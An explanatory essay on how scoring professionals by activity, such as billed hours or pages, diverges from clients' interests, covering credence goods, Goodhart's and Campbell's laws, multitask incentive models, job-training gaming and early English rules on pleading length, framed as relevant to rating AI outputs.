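# When professionals are scored on activity instead of their clients' interests, and what this implies for rating AI outputs

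## What does it mean to score a professional on activity?

People who hire a lawyer, a doctor, a broker or a financial adviser mostly want a result that is hard to measure, such as a settled dispute, relief from pain or enough money to retire on. The firms, hospitals and insurers that pay and rank these professionals often count activity instead, such as hours, procedures, trades or pages. Economists, psychologists and management scholars have written about this gap since at least the 1970s. It now concerns AI systems too, because developers train and compare models partly on ratings of their outputs.

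Suppose a baker has paid £40,000 for an oven that never worked, and the supplier refuses to refund her. She wants to end the dispute cheaply so that she can buy another oven. Her lawyer thinks a stiff letter and two phone calls, six hours' work in all, would bring an offer of £30,000. Going to court would take about 150 hours and would probably recover the full £40,000. The firm charges £200 an hour, and each side pays its own costs, so after fees she would keep £28,800 from the settlement or about £10,000 from a win in court. But the firm scores its lawyers on the hours they bill, so her lawyer would score about 25 times as much for going to court as for settling.

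The baker is the principal, the person whose interests the work should serve. Her lawyer is a professional agent, someone a principal hires to act for her because they have expertise she lacks. Billed hours are an activity measure, a score that counts how much work someone does or how much they produce. The firm could instead use an outcome measure, which counts results such as cases won, but that would not help the baker, since a settlement is not a win and the trial probably is. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the score and what benefits the principal. In her case, the course that adds 144 hours to the lawyer's record leaves her £18,800 worse off. Metric gaming means raising a score in ways that do not serve the purpose it was introduced for. If the firm introduced timesheets to see who was doing their share of the work, a lawyer who redrafts a good letter three times to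 fill the afternoon is gaming them.

Conflicts like the baker's are common. In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix lists several, including the estate agent who would rather sell quickly than get a high price and the grocer who packs an online order with food close to its expiry date. According to LaCroix, the agent's aims in such cases differ from the principal's, and the agent knows things that the principal does not. The difference in aims would do little harm alone, because a principal who could see everything the agent sees could write a contract that left no room for the agent's own aims. The baker cannot write that contract because she does not know that six hours would be enough.

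### What the client cannot judge, even afterwards

Most buyers eventually find out whether they made a mistake. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, an experimental study that Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer co-wrote, uses the stock examples. Petrol is an ordinary good, because everyone knows what it is and where to get it. Clothes are a search good, because a shopper can inspect them before paying, and wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good to this older classification. A credence good is a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether she needed it or whether the seller did it well. The paper's typical example was repairs.

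*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that a garage's customer can tell whether her car runs. If it does, she cannot tell whether the mechanic did the right repair or a much bigger one, and she may not know whether he did the repair on the bill. The paper divides the possible harm into undertreatment, where the customer needs the elaborate service but gets the simple one; overtreatment, where she needs the simple service but gets the elaborate one; and overcharging, where she needs and gets the simple service but pays for the elaborate one. The baker who goes to court ends up with a cheque, a bill and a judgment in her favour. Her file doesn't mention the £30,000 offer that nobody sought, so she may well recommend the firm to her friends.

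It is harder to establish how often experts exploit this, for the same reason that clients cannot see it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors may be healthier than their patients, or more afraid of surgery, so the difference does not directly measure needless operations. But we would expect such a difference if medical knowledge protected people from needless surgery. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also cite a Department of Transportation survey that classified more than half of car repairs as unnecessary.

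A client's ignorance doesn't always lead to harm. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers have reason to set prices that keep them honest when customers are much alike, having one expert diagnose and another treat makes little sense, and the customer can either verify the treatment or hold the expert liable for an inadequate one. Legal clients fail at least the first condition, since one may need help with a dispute over an oven and the next with a divorce.

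### Why firms count activity all the same

Counting hours has real advantages over the alternatives, so a firm need not be greedy or stupid to choose it, even though hours look like a poor measure when the client wants a dispute ended.

Lawyers record their hours the day they work them, but the quality of their advice can take years to become clear. A will, for example, is tested only after the client dies. A manager deciding on promotions in December can't wait that long.

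Other people can also check activity. A partner can compare a timesheet with the letters, calls and court filings, and a judge can do the same if the client disputes the bill. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that in many repair trades the chamber of commerce issues standard working times for common jobs, so a customer can compare them with the hours on her bill. Nobody could issue a similar table for how much it is worth to a client to have a dispute over with.

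Outcomes also depend on luck. A lawyer can prepare a case faultlessly and lose it because a witness forgets a date, and some economic models of expert services allow for this by making success partly random. A firm that paid only for victories would make its lawyers carry that risk, and would sometimes reward a careless one who drew a weak opponent. Hours are a steadier measure because a lawyer gets credit for the hours worked whatever the judge decides.

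All of these are merits of the record, and they hold whether or not the baker needed the 150 hours.

### Pay, rank and the idea of good work

People who call a score an incentive are usually thinking of money, but a score can also influence a professional in other ways. The American social psychologist Donald Campbell collected examples of the different kinds of influence in a paper on evaluating public programmes, although he did not sort them this way.

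In Texarkana, outside contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. Campbell (1976) reports in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the contractors taught the answers to particular questions that would be on the final test.

Scoring on activity can also work through rank and promotion. Campbell cites the sociologist Peter Blau's account of an employment office that evaluated its staff by the number of cases they handled. Campbell mentions no bonus, but the staff responded with quick interviews that did little for job seekers. Lawyers on fixed salaries could likewise still try to bill more hours if they knew that partnerships went to the highest billers.

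Scoring activity can also change what people think good work is, and this effect is the hardest to see. Early in the Vietnam War the official estimates of enemy casualties were, in Campbell's account, impossible to verify and too large to believe. The American military therefore introduced the body count, which covered only the dead whom the enemy left on the battlefield. Officers accepted that this cautious reform would give too low a figure. They then began to judge battalions by it, and having bodies to count became a goal alongside or in place of holding territory. Campbell also explains the massacre at My Lai this way, but he offers no evidence for that. His more modest observation, that people can come to see a count as the purpose of their job, is the useful one for professional work. A trainee lawyer who has only ever heard colleagues praise thick files may come to believe that clients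 pay for thick files, and abolishing a bonus will not change her mind.

### Distortion without a false entry

Suppose the baker's lawyer takes the case to court, works 150 hours and truthfully records 150. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the timesheet, although the baker would have been better off without at least 144 of those hours. If the lawyer had worked only 100 hours and recorded 150, that would be fraud, because the record would not match the work, and an auditor could prove it from the lawyer's diary and phone records. Distortion is a mismatch between the score and the client's interest, so it can be large even when the record is perfect.

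Writers on credence goods, including Dulleck and Kerschbamer, often use "fraud" both for billing for work that wasn't done and for doing work that wasn't needed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's garage example shows why the two should be distinguished. If the customer cannot see the repair and pays only when the car runs, a dishonest mechanic will do the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one, because doing the expensive one would only cost him money. If the customer can ask for the replaced parts, the mechanic can no longer bill for work he hasn't done, so he has to carry out the needless repair to get the higher profit. In this model, stricter checking makes the record accurate but leaves the customer no better off.

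How busy the expert is may also matter. Dulleck and Kerschbamer read Darby and Karni as analysing needless treatment when experts have spare capacity, and bills for work not done when customers want more than the experts can supply. By that logic, unnecessary research memos would be more likely in a firm with idle associates, and padded timesheets in one that is turning clients away.

Distortion does not require bad faith either. The lawyer may sincerely think that the baker deserves her full £40,000, and a cautious person can always find an honest reason for one more round of research. The Texarkana contractors are harder to judge, because their conduct falls between that lawyer's and that of a lawyer who invents hours. Their pupils really did give those answers, so nobody had falsified a score, and the contractors argued that everyone had agreed to define the goal as higher marks on that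 one test. According to Campbell, most people thought it a scandal anyway. What the contractors did was metric gaming, and so is inventing hours.

### Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell

Three general ideas about scores recur in this literature. All date from the mid-1970s, and writers often treat them as one, but they describe different failures.

In his 1975 article on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B, the management scholar Steven Kerr argued that organisations reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another, and that they should reward the behaviour they hope for. On his view, the baker's law firm is wrong to reward hours while hoping for satisfied clients, even if no lawyer has yet changed his habits. According to *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), much of the later work on accounting and control took Kerr's advice to be about pay and stopped looking at the other ways companies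 shape behaviour. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) object to the word "folly". They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that an apparently inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. A law firm needs both fee income and clients who come back, so it might reasonably count the fees and rely on its lawyers' professional conscience for the rest. This explains why a firm would score lawyers on fees, but it doesn't help a client whose lawyer has less conscience than the firm assumed.

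Goodhart's law grew out of a failed forecast. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, worked on a study which found that the public's demand for money had a fairly stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending, since it could rely on interest rates instead. After the controls were lifted, broad money (a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the equation predicted. Goodhart attributes much of this growth to banks competing for deposits by offering better terms under the new regime, though critics blamed lax policy. Similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. Goodhart (1997), in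 *Whither Now?*, recalls making this the basis of "a jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, whose papers the Reserve Bank of Australia published the next year. As Goodhart (2006) words it, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

The banks in that story were chasing deposits under new rules, and a relationship that had held under the old rules stopped holding, but nobody was scoring them. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin, later extended the idea to performance scores, as McIntyre (2000) records. Her 1997 article *'Improving ratings'* is about audits of British universities, in which auditors examined how the institution provided for students' education more than the education itself. Her version leaves out the central bank and the equation, so it applies to any target: "When a measure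 becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, quotes it in connection with examination results.

Soviet factories are the classic example. Before planners set production goals, total weight and number of items were both useful summaries of what a factory produced. Once there were goals, a nail factory would make its largest nails if the goal was weight and its smallest if the goal was number of items. But Strathern's claim that a measure "ceases" to be a good one when it becomes a target is too strong for most cases. A lawyer who bills 2,000 hours a year has almost certainly worked more than one who bills 200, even if the firm relies heavily on that figure to judge them.

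Campbell makes the claim a matter of degree and adds an effect on the work itself, which Goodhart's and Strathern's formulas leave out. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, he writes, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. He counts these as two laws. Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, illustrate both. Officers who need a better rate can falsify the figure by leaving complaints unrecorded until they have solved them. They can also distort justice by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he may not have committed.

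To support the part about degree, Campbell compares two sets of figures from Chicago. The vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had hardly any, yet people distrusted the votes and believed the census. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently. The comparison rests on his own judgement of which figures deserved trust, and he calls his evidence as a whole "predominantly anecdotal". Applied to the baker's firm, his two laws predict that billed hours will become a worse guide to who works hard and that disputes like hers will take longer to end.

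## How does such a score pull work away from the client?

Campbell's laws predict that a heavily used score will distort the work, but they don't let us calculate how much, or tell a harmful score from a tolerable one. Economists have a small model for doing both. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, presents it as a repair to the older theory of incentives, which he admits could not represent the problem Kerr described. In the older theory the agent has a single task, so he can do too little of it but cannot do the wrong thing. The repaired version adds a second task, so he can also put his effort into the wrong one.

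### A lawyer with two tasks

Take the lawyer in the oven dispute, and suppose that he can put effort into drafting, a1, and into advice on settling early, a2. The value of his work to the client is

y = f1a1 + f2a2

where f1 is what a unit of drafting is worth to her and f2 is what a unit of advice is worth. The firm cannot see y, so it keeps a score:

p = g1a1 + g2a2

Here g1 and g2 are the points that one unit of each task adds to the score. The firm pays him s + bp, a salary s plus a bonus b for every point. The burden of his effort is (a1² + a2²)/2, so each further unit of a task is more tiresome than the last. Luck affects both the value and the score, but I leave it out of the formulas for now because it makes no difference to a lawyer who does not mind risk.

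The lawyer chooses the efforts that leave him best off, counting his pay and subtracting the cost of the work:

s + b(g1a1 + g2a2) − (a1² + a2²)/2

One more unit of drafting adds bg1 to his bonus and takes a1 in effort. He keeps drafting until the two are equal, so a1 = bg1. By the same reasoning, a2 = bg2. If a stands for the pair of efforts and g for the pair of points, then a = bg.

Neither f1 nor f2 appears in that result. The size of the bonus determines how hard he works, and the points determine how he divides his effort. The client's interests affect neither.

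Suppose f = (1, 2) and g = (2, 0.5). Advice is worth twice as much to the client as drafting but adds a quarter as many points, perhaps because a phone call takes ten minutes and a set of court papers takes three days. Whatever bonus the firm pays, this lawyer will do four times as much drafting as advising, although the client would like him to do twice as much advising as drafting.

### The best bonus, and how much it achieves

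A sensible test of the arrangement is its surplus, the value to the client minus the cost of the lawyer's effort. Salary and bonus cancel out because they only move money between the two sides. If the two sides could agree on the efforts, they would choose a1 = f1 and a2 = f2, and the surplus would be |f|²/2, where |f|² means f1² + f2². In the example, this surplus is 2.5.

With a bonus, the efforts are bg, and the surplus becomes

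b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

where f·g stands for f1g1 + f2g2. The first term grows in step with the bonus and the second grows with its square, so the surplus rises, reaches a peak and falls. The peak is at

b* = f·g/|g|²

and the surplus there is (f·g)²/(2|g|²). Dividing by the best possible surplus, |f|²/2, gives the share that the best bonus achieves:

(f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

θ is the angle between f and g when they are drawn as arrows from the origin of a graph, with drafting on the horizontal axis and advice on the vertical axis. The best bonus achieves everything when the arrows point the same way and nothing when they are at right angles. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, proves the same result for any number of tasks and scores.

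For the lawyer, f·g is 3 and |g|² is 4.25, so the best bonus is about 0.71. The arrows are about 49 degrees apart, and the share is about 42%.

| | Drafting | Advice | Value to client | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts the two sides would agree on | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| No bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Bonus of 1.41 | 2.82 | 0.71 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 0 |

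So more than half of the possible surplus is lost even though the firm has chosen the best bonus, the lawyer works hard and the timesheet is honest. The firm cannot recover it by changing b, because that only makes the lawyer's arrow longer or shorter. Changing the units would not help either, because if the firm awarded ten times as many points for everything, the best bonus would be a tenth as large and the lawyer would do the same work.

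The last row could mislead a manager into strengthening the lawyer's incentive, because at a bonus of 0.71 the client gets less than half the value she could have had. Doubling the bonus would double the value to the client, but it would also quadruple the cost of the lawyer's effort, and she would have to pay at least that much for the lawyer to take the job. In this model, doubling the best bonus leaves no surplus, whatever the values of f and g.

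The problem is worse if drafting harms the client. Suppose each further letter annoys the supplier and makes a settlement less likely, so that f = (−1, 2). Then f·g is −1 and the best bonus is about −0.24, which means the firm should fine the lawyer for each point. If the firm cannot fine him, the best bonus is zero. At a bonus of 0.5, for instance, he would do one unit of drafting and a quarter of a unit of advising, and the client would be 0.5 worse off than if he had done no work.

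### When the tasks compete for the same hours

The model has two odd features. A lawyer without a bonus does no work, although plenty of people on fixed salaries work hard. Also, doing one task never makes the other harder. The bonus in the example raised advice from 0 to 0.35, because advice earned a few points and drafting did not leave the lawyer too tired or busy to give it. Gibbons notes that his cost formula rules out competition between tasks for the agent's attention, which he calls potentially important.

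Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model that case in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. The agent in their model divides one stock of attention among his tasks, so the more he gives to one, the harder it becomes to attend to the others. They also assume that people enjoy work up to a point, or at least don't mind it, and need an incentive only to do more.

Their leading example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests, and preferred a flat salary. In the model either side can be right, depending on how far one kind of teaching displaces the other. If the employer can measure only the first task, the best bonus is positive or negative according to the sign of

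B1 − B2 × (C12/C22)

B1 and B2 are the values of a small increase in each task, and the fraction is how much of the second task the agent gives up for each added unit of the first. Suppose an hour of drafting is worth 1 and an hour of advice is worth 2. If each extra hour of drafting displaces 20 minutes of advice, the expression comes to a third, and some bonus is still worth paying. If it displaces more than half an hour of advice, the expression is negative. If the lawyer could easily escape a fine for drafting by recording less of it, the firm should then pay no bonus, even if the timesheet is perfectly accurate.

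Holmstrom and Milgrom take the argument furthest with the example of a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, his attention to detail or the helpfulness of his advice, and without these the job is worth nothing to her. On a fixed fee, the builder works as long as he is content to, and since he does not care how he divides that time, he divides it as she wishes. If she adds a bonus for speed, however small, every hour he spends on detail costs him money, so he puts all his attention into finishing and the job becomes worthless to her. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk at all.

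The argument would explain why home remodeling contracts so rarely include a bonus or penalty for timing, even though delays are common. Such clauses are normal in commercial building, where buyers can specify and check quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that the reason could instead be that homeowners keep changing the design, which would make a deadline unenforceable.

They find a similar pattern in fast food. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee kept at least 90% of each dollar of sales, whereas the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. The restaurants were otherwise much alike. According to the theory, a franchisee can safely be given a strong incentive to sell today because he also owns the restaurant's future value, which nobody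 can measure well, whereas a hired manager with the same incentive would let the restaurant deteriorate.

These comparisons fit the theory but are weak evidence about how a bonus changes behaviour, because companies chose the contracts for their own reasons. A more direct test comes from a pilot scheme at Jobcentre Plus, the British employment agency, which paid teams bonuses for several targets, some of which it could measure much more precisely than others. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) summarise the results in *The Performance of Performance Standards*. The number of people placed in jobs responded to the bonuses, but the less precise measures of quality hardly did. Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict this imbalance, but quality did not collapse as it does in the builder's case. The builder gives up on quality altogether only because he doesn't otherwise care how he spends his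 day, which is true of few professionals.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else, and tie only the first person's pay strongly to results. A law firm could assign drafting and advice to different people, though the person advising the client would then know less about the documents.

### Precise scores and past correlations

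A firm might defend its timesheets by pointing out that clients usually recovered a lot of money in past disputes that took many hours.

The economist George Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that paying an agent on anything other than the principal's own objective generally falls short of the ideal, even if the agent does not mind risk. Gibbons uses Baker's later work to explain why a score that has correlated with the principal's objective in the past may still be a poor one. A division's accounting earnings and its company's share price may correlate closely because both rise in a boom and fall in a recession. But earnings reflect only what managers do for the short run, so a manager paid on earnings will neglect the long run.

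The old files have the same weakness. A dispute over a factory takes more hours than one over an oven, and there is more money to recover. Hours and recoveries would therefore rise together across the firm's cases even if half the hours in every case were useless. The firm needs to know whether an additional hour helps that case's client. In the model, that depends on the angle between f and g, which the firm can learn little about from the files.

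Even an accurate score can pull work away from the client. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) describes performance measures by two separate properties, distortion and risk. A timesheet correct to the minute carries almost no risk for the lawyer, since he knows what his work will earn, but in the example above it still achieves only 42% of the best surplus.

Compare it with a score that has the right direction but a lot of luck in it, such as the opinion of a senior partner who reads the file, shares the client's priorities and is unpredictable. A lawyer who dislikes risk will want compensation for an uncertain bonus. In the standard version of the model that costs rb²σ²/2, where r is his dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the luck. With g equal to f, the share of the surplus that the best bonus achieves is then

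|f|²/(|f|² + rσ²)

If rσ² is 5, as large as |f|², the partner's erratic opinion still yields half of the best surplus. The exact timesheet does better only when rσ² exceeds about 6.8. Firms can easily get this comparison wrong, because they can see when two partners disagree about a file but can't tell a distorted timesheet from a good one.

### How people game a score

In the model, the lawyer can raise his score only by doing more of some task. Real professionals have other options. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) lists three: moving effort to what is easy to measure, exploiting classification rules, and distorting the timing of decisions. For professional work, a slightly different list is more useful: shifting effort, inflating volume, choosing easy cases, shifting timing, and falsifying.

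The lawyer shifts effort when he drafts instead of advising. Teachers in Chicago's public schools did the same after the schools introduced an accountability policy in 1996–97. According to a study that Heckman and colleagues describe, achievement in mathematics and reading rose sharply, but teachers also moved effort away from science and social studies, where less depended on the results.

Inflating volume means producing more of whatever counts than anyone needs. American law schools care about their *U.S. News* ranking, which depends partly on how many graduates find work, and Ederer and colleagues report that some schools created make-work jobs for their own graduates. A lawyer can similarly inflate volume by writing a memo that nobody will read.

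Choosing easy cases changes who receives the work without changing the work itself. Some law schools cut their number of full-time students to raise the median entrance score. In public services, the usual name for this is cream skimming, and it is hard to judge whether it does harm. A job-training centre that admits the applicants most likely to find work may be neglecting those who need training most, but the applicants it admits may also be the ones who gain most from the course. Heckman and colleagues therefore argue that to prove harm, one must show not only that a centre prefers the job-ready but also that they benefit less than the people turned away. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied providers whose contracts moved from partly to wholly performance-based pay. They found cream skimming, but it had little effect on the programmes' outcomes. Full performance pay seemed to increase job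 placements for workers who were already fairly employable, though the jobs did not last any longer.

An agent can also improve a score by changing when things happen, without changing the work or the cases. At the H. J. Heinz Company, division managers received a bonus only if earnings rose from one year to the next. According to an account Gibbons cites, they kept earnings growing steadily by adjusting when shipments went out and prepaying for services, at some cost to the firm.

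Falsifying means entering something untrue. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography pupils answers to the state's basic-skills tests to improve her own rating. This form is the easiest for outsiders to detect from the records alone. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classrooms where unexpected jumps in scores coincided with suspicious patterns of answers, a combination that honest teaching should rarely produce.

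A single act can fit more than one of these descriptions. In another of Gibbons's examples, Dun & Bradstreet's sales staff earned commission only if a customer bought a larger subscription to credit reports than the year before. In 1989 the company faced lawsuits alleging that the sales staff had overstated customers' past usage to sell them more. If the allegation was true, the staff falsified usage figures to increase the sales that determined their commission.

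### Job-training centres and the 90-day window

The best-documented case of shifted timing comes from the US Job Training Partnership Act. Under the Act, local centres trained disadvantaged people for work and received extra money if they met their performance standards. The most important standard in the late 1980s was the share of trainees who had a job at "termination", the date a centre formally released them from the programme.

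A centre could choose when to release a trainee within 90 days of the end of her course, and it recorded whether she had a job on the day it chose. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) studied how centres used that freedom. They used data from 1987 to 1989 from the National JTPA Study, a large evaluation of the programme.

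If a trainee had a job on the last day of her course, the centre's best tactic was to release her at once, before she could lose it. If she had none, the centre should wait until she found one or the 90 days ran out. Courty and Marschke found behaviour of this kind and estimated that it raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%. This gain of 11.3 percentage points required no teaching, since people find and lose jobs all the time. About a quarter of the trainees who had a job on their release date no longer held it three months later.

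A second tactic arose in June, at the end of the programme year. A centre would have some people who had finished their courses but were still out of work, and it could release them then or carry them into the next year. Suppose the standard is 60%, the centre has already released 100 people, and another 25 are waiting without jobs. If 80 of the 100 had work, the centre can release all 25 and still win its award, because 80 out of 125 is 64%. If only 66 had work, it should release 10, which brings the rate to exactly 60%, and keep the other 15 for next year. If 55 had work, it has already missed the award, so it may as well release all 25 and start the new year without them.

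The records matched this pattern too. Centres kept unemployed trainees enrolled longer than employed ones, but released them sooner if their courses ended in the last three months of the programme year. Centres that were far above or far below the standard released these late finishers even sooner.

All this might be harmless. If a ministry knows that every centre adds 11 points to its figure, it can subtract them, and no trainee is worse off. To separate such cases from harmful ones, Courty and Marschke's chapter in the book by Heckman and colleagues describes each action by what it adds to the score, what it adds to the real objective and what resources it uses. An action that raises the score but uses no resources and achieves nothing is "accounting manipulation". If it also wastes resources or damages the objective, they call it "gaming", a narrower use of the word than in "metric gaming".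 If it does some good, but less than the same effort would have done elsewhere, it is "marginal misallocation".

They conclude that the centres' behaviour was gaming in their sense. Training raised earnings less in the centres that manipulated release dates more. Centres were also more likely to cut courses short in June, and people trained that month gained less. The comparison between centres is open to doubt, because a badly run centre might both teach worse and pay more attention to its figures. The June results are harder to explain that way, since bad management would presumably do harm all year. Most likely, staff who were busy choosing whom to release had less time to train people.

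In the early 1990s the government began to measure employment three months after release instead. Some evidence suggests that centres then offered short-term help, such as transport allowances, to keep people in work until the day of the check. If people game a score once it counts, its correlation with the real objective should fall after it is introduced. Courty and Marschke compared the periods before and after the change in *A General Test of Gaming* and found evidence of such a fall. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and a further reason not to trust a correlation measured before anyone was paid on the score.

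At about the same time, the government dropped another measure, which judged centres on how little they spent for each trainee who found work. Officials blamed it for a shortage of long courses. Without it, centres did offer more classroom vocational training, the longest and most expensive kind, but this raised earnings less than the other main kinds of training. The abandoned measure had been steering centres in a useful direction, and officials had misjudged it despite years of running the programme.

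Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, found that most of the wider evidence concerned how performance systems fail to raise the average benefit of training and how they encourage cream skimming and strategic behaviour.

### Conscience, reputation and who sets the bonus

The lawyer in the two-task model cares only about his own pay. Suppose instead that he gives the client's gain half the weight of his own pay, so his efforts become a = bg + f/2. On a flat salary, he does half a unit of drafting and one unit of advising, which achieves 75% of the best surplus, compared with 42% for a selfish lawyer under the best possible bonus. A bonus of about 0.35 would raise the share to 86%, but if the firm kept the old bonus of 0.71, the share would be 75%, the same as on a flat salary.

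A larger bonus for measured work can also be safe if workers' consciences draw them to the neglected task. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, study managers who divide resources between profits, which are easy to measure, and social impact, which is not. Investors may do better with a manager who cares more about impact than they do, because they can then reward profits strongly without the manager neglecting impact. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) makes the same argument and rejects the more obvious remedy, a bigger bonus for the badly measured goal, because it would encourage more gaming. A law firm following this argument would hire lawyers who are almost too willing to settle, then pay them by the hour. The approach depends on choosing the right people, and on their preferences lasting through years of being paid for something else.

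Reputation and repeat business are missing too. Gibbons discusses "relational contracts", informal understandings that the parties keep because they would lose future dealings by breaking them. They let an employer reward things that no court could measure. At Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer known for its piece rates, about half of a worker's pay was a bonus that depended on a supervisor's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Such promises hold only while each side values its reputation more than the gain from breaking its word, and Budde shows that an employer's promise of a subjective bonus is not always credible.

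Reputation has a further weakness in legal work. The baker may never have another dispute, and she knows of nothing to warn others about. An insurer that sends the same firm 300 similar claims a year can compare them and take its business elsewhere. Repeat business therefore gives far more protection to clients who can judge the work than to those who cannot.

The model also has a single principal who both pays the lawyer and benefits from his work, and its best bonus is the one this principal would choose. In a law firm, the client benefits but the firm sets the bonus. Suppose the firm bills the client one unit of money for every point on the score. The bonus that maximises the total the firm and the lawyer have to share is then 1, whatever the values of f. In the original example, this bonus yields 35% of the best surplus. In the example where drafting does harm, the right bonus for the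 client was zero, but the firm still chooses 1. The lawyer then does two units of drafting and half a unit of advising, and the firm bills the client 4.25 for work that has left her 1 worse off.

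## What happened when lawyers were paid by the page and then by the hour?

Lawyers and court clerks across Europe were long paid by the page, roughly like the hypothetical law firm that bills its client for every point on its lawyers' score. Adam Smith wrote in *On the Revenue of the Sovereign or Commonwealth*, part of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), that the custom in modern Europe was to pay them, on most occasions, by the number of pages they had to write. English judges had been trying to limit the number of pages since at least 1593.

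### Sixteen sheets

In an Elizabethan lawsuit, the plaintiff filed a bill of complaint and the defendant an answer, then the plaintiff filed a replication and the defendant a rejoinder. In November 1593 the Star Chamber, a royal court at Westminster, heard a dispute over the River Lea in which these papers had grown far too long. Hawarde reports in *Les reportes del cases in Camera Stellata* that the written questions for witnesses alone took up four yards of parchment, and that the judges asked for a remedy.

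The Lord Keeper responded by making any plaintiff whose bill ran to more than sixteen sheets pay for the defendant's copy of the excess. A defendant with a long answer had to do the same for the plaintiff. Someone who filed 120 sheets would pay for copying 104 of them. Before the rule, the other side had presumably paid for this copying, so a long pleading was also a way to run up an opponent's expenses. A party who put unnecessary matter into the first sixteen sheets had to pay costs too.

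If lawyers were the ones who gained from length, the rule penalised the wrong person. A client could hardly tell which sheets his case needed, and he would now pay for the unnecessary ones twice, once to the lawyer who drafted them and once for his opponent's copy. In 1596 Lord Keeper Thomas Egerton issued ordinances for the Court of Chancery, which Rawlins first printed in *General Orders, Rules, Means, and Suggestions* in 1831. Under them, a barrister who signed a needlessly long pleading faced a fine of at least forty shillings, and the older orders against the parties stayed in force.

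Egerton also required every copied sheet in Chancery to contain fifteen lines, "written orderly and unwastfully". A minimum number of lines stops a clerk who charges by the sheet from earning more by writing large, but not from adding words that nobody needs. By Smith's time the courts also specified how many words each line should have, and attorneys and clerks had responded by multiplying words "beyond all necessity". Smith believed that this had corrupted the legal language of every court in Europe. He gives no figures, and he mentions the habit mainly to warn that judges paid from a tax on court documents would face a similar temptation. Still, we would expect the sequence he describes, because anyone can count lines, but judging whether a case needs them requires understanding the case.

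The best-known long pleading is from Mylward v Weldon, also in 1596, mostly because of the punishment. The Laboratorium's *Lawyers Never Learn* reprints the main part of the order. The replication ran to "six score sheets of paper", and the court thought sixteen would have been enough. Richard Mylward, the plaintiff's son, confessed to drafting it and writing it out. The court told the Warden of the Fleet, a London prison, to cut a hole in the middle of the document, put Richard's head through it with the written side facing outward, and lead him bareheaded around Westminster Hall while the courts were sitting.

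Writers often infer that this story is about fees. The court's stated complaint was about length, and a son drafting for his father may not have charged by the sheet, or at all. He may have wanted to burden Weldon with copying costs, or he may have been a bad draftsman. The rules of 1593 and 1596 are better evidence that money was involved, because nobody would regulate who pays for the seventeenth sheet, or how many lines it holds, unless sheets cost somebody money.

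Smith approved of some payment for effort. He admired the French parlements, whose judges lived mainly on fees from litigants. A judge at Toulouse had a salary of about £6 11s a year, the wages of a footman, but a diligent one made a comfortable living from his share of the fees. Smith suggested that courts could divide such fees according to the hours and days each judge had spent on a case. He wanted regulation to fix the fees, and a cashier to hold them and pay the judges only after the decision. Because the total was fixed, a judge who worked longer would get a larger share without the litigants paying more, whereas an attorney paid by the page increased his client's bill by writing more pages.

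### Taking length out of the bill

Parliament eventually tried ignoring length, at first for one small class of documents. The *Leases Act, 1845* required the official who checked lawyers' bills for deeds made under it to consider "not the length of such deed, but only the skill and labour employed", together with the responsibility involved. The official's judgment thus replaced a measure of length, much as a senior partner's view of the file could replace the timesheet in the two-task model.

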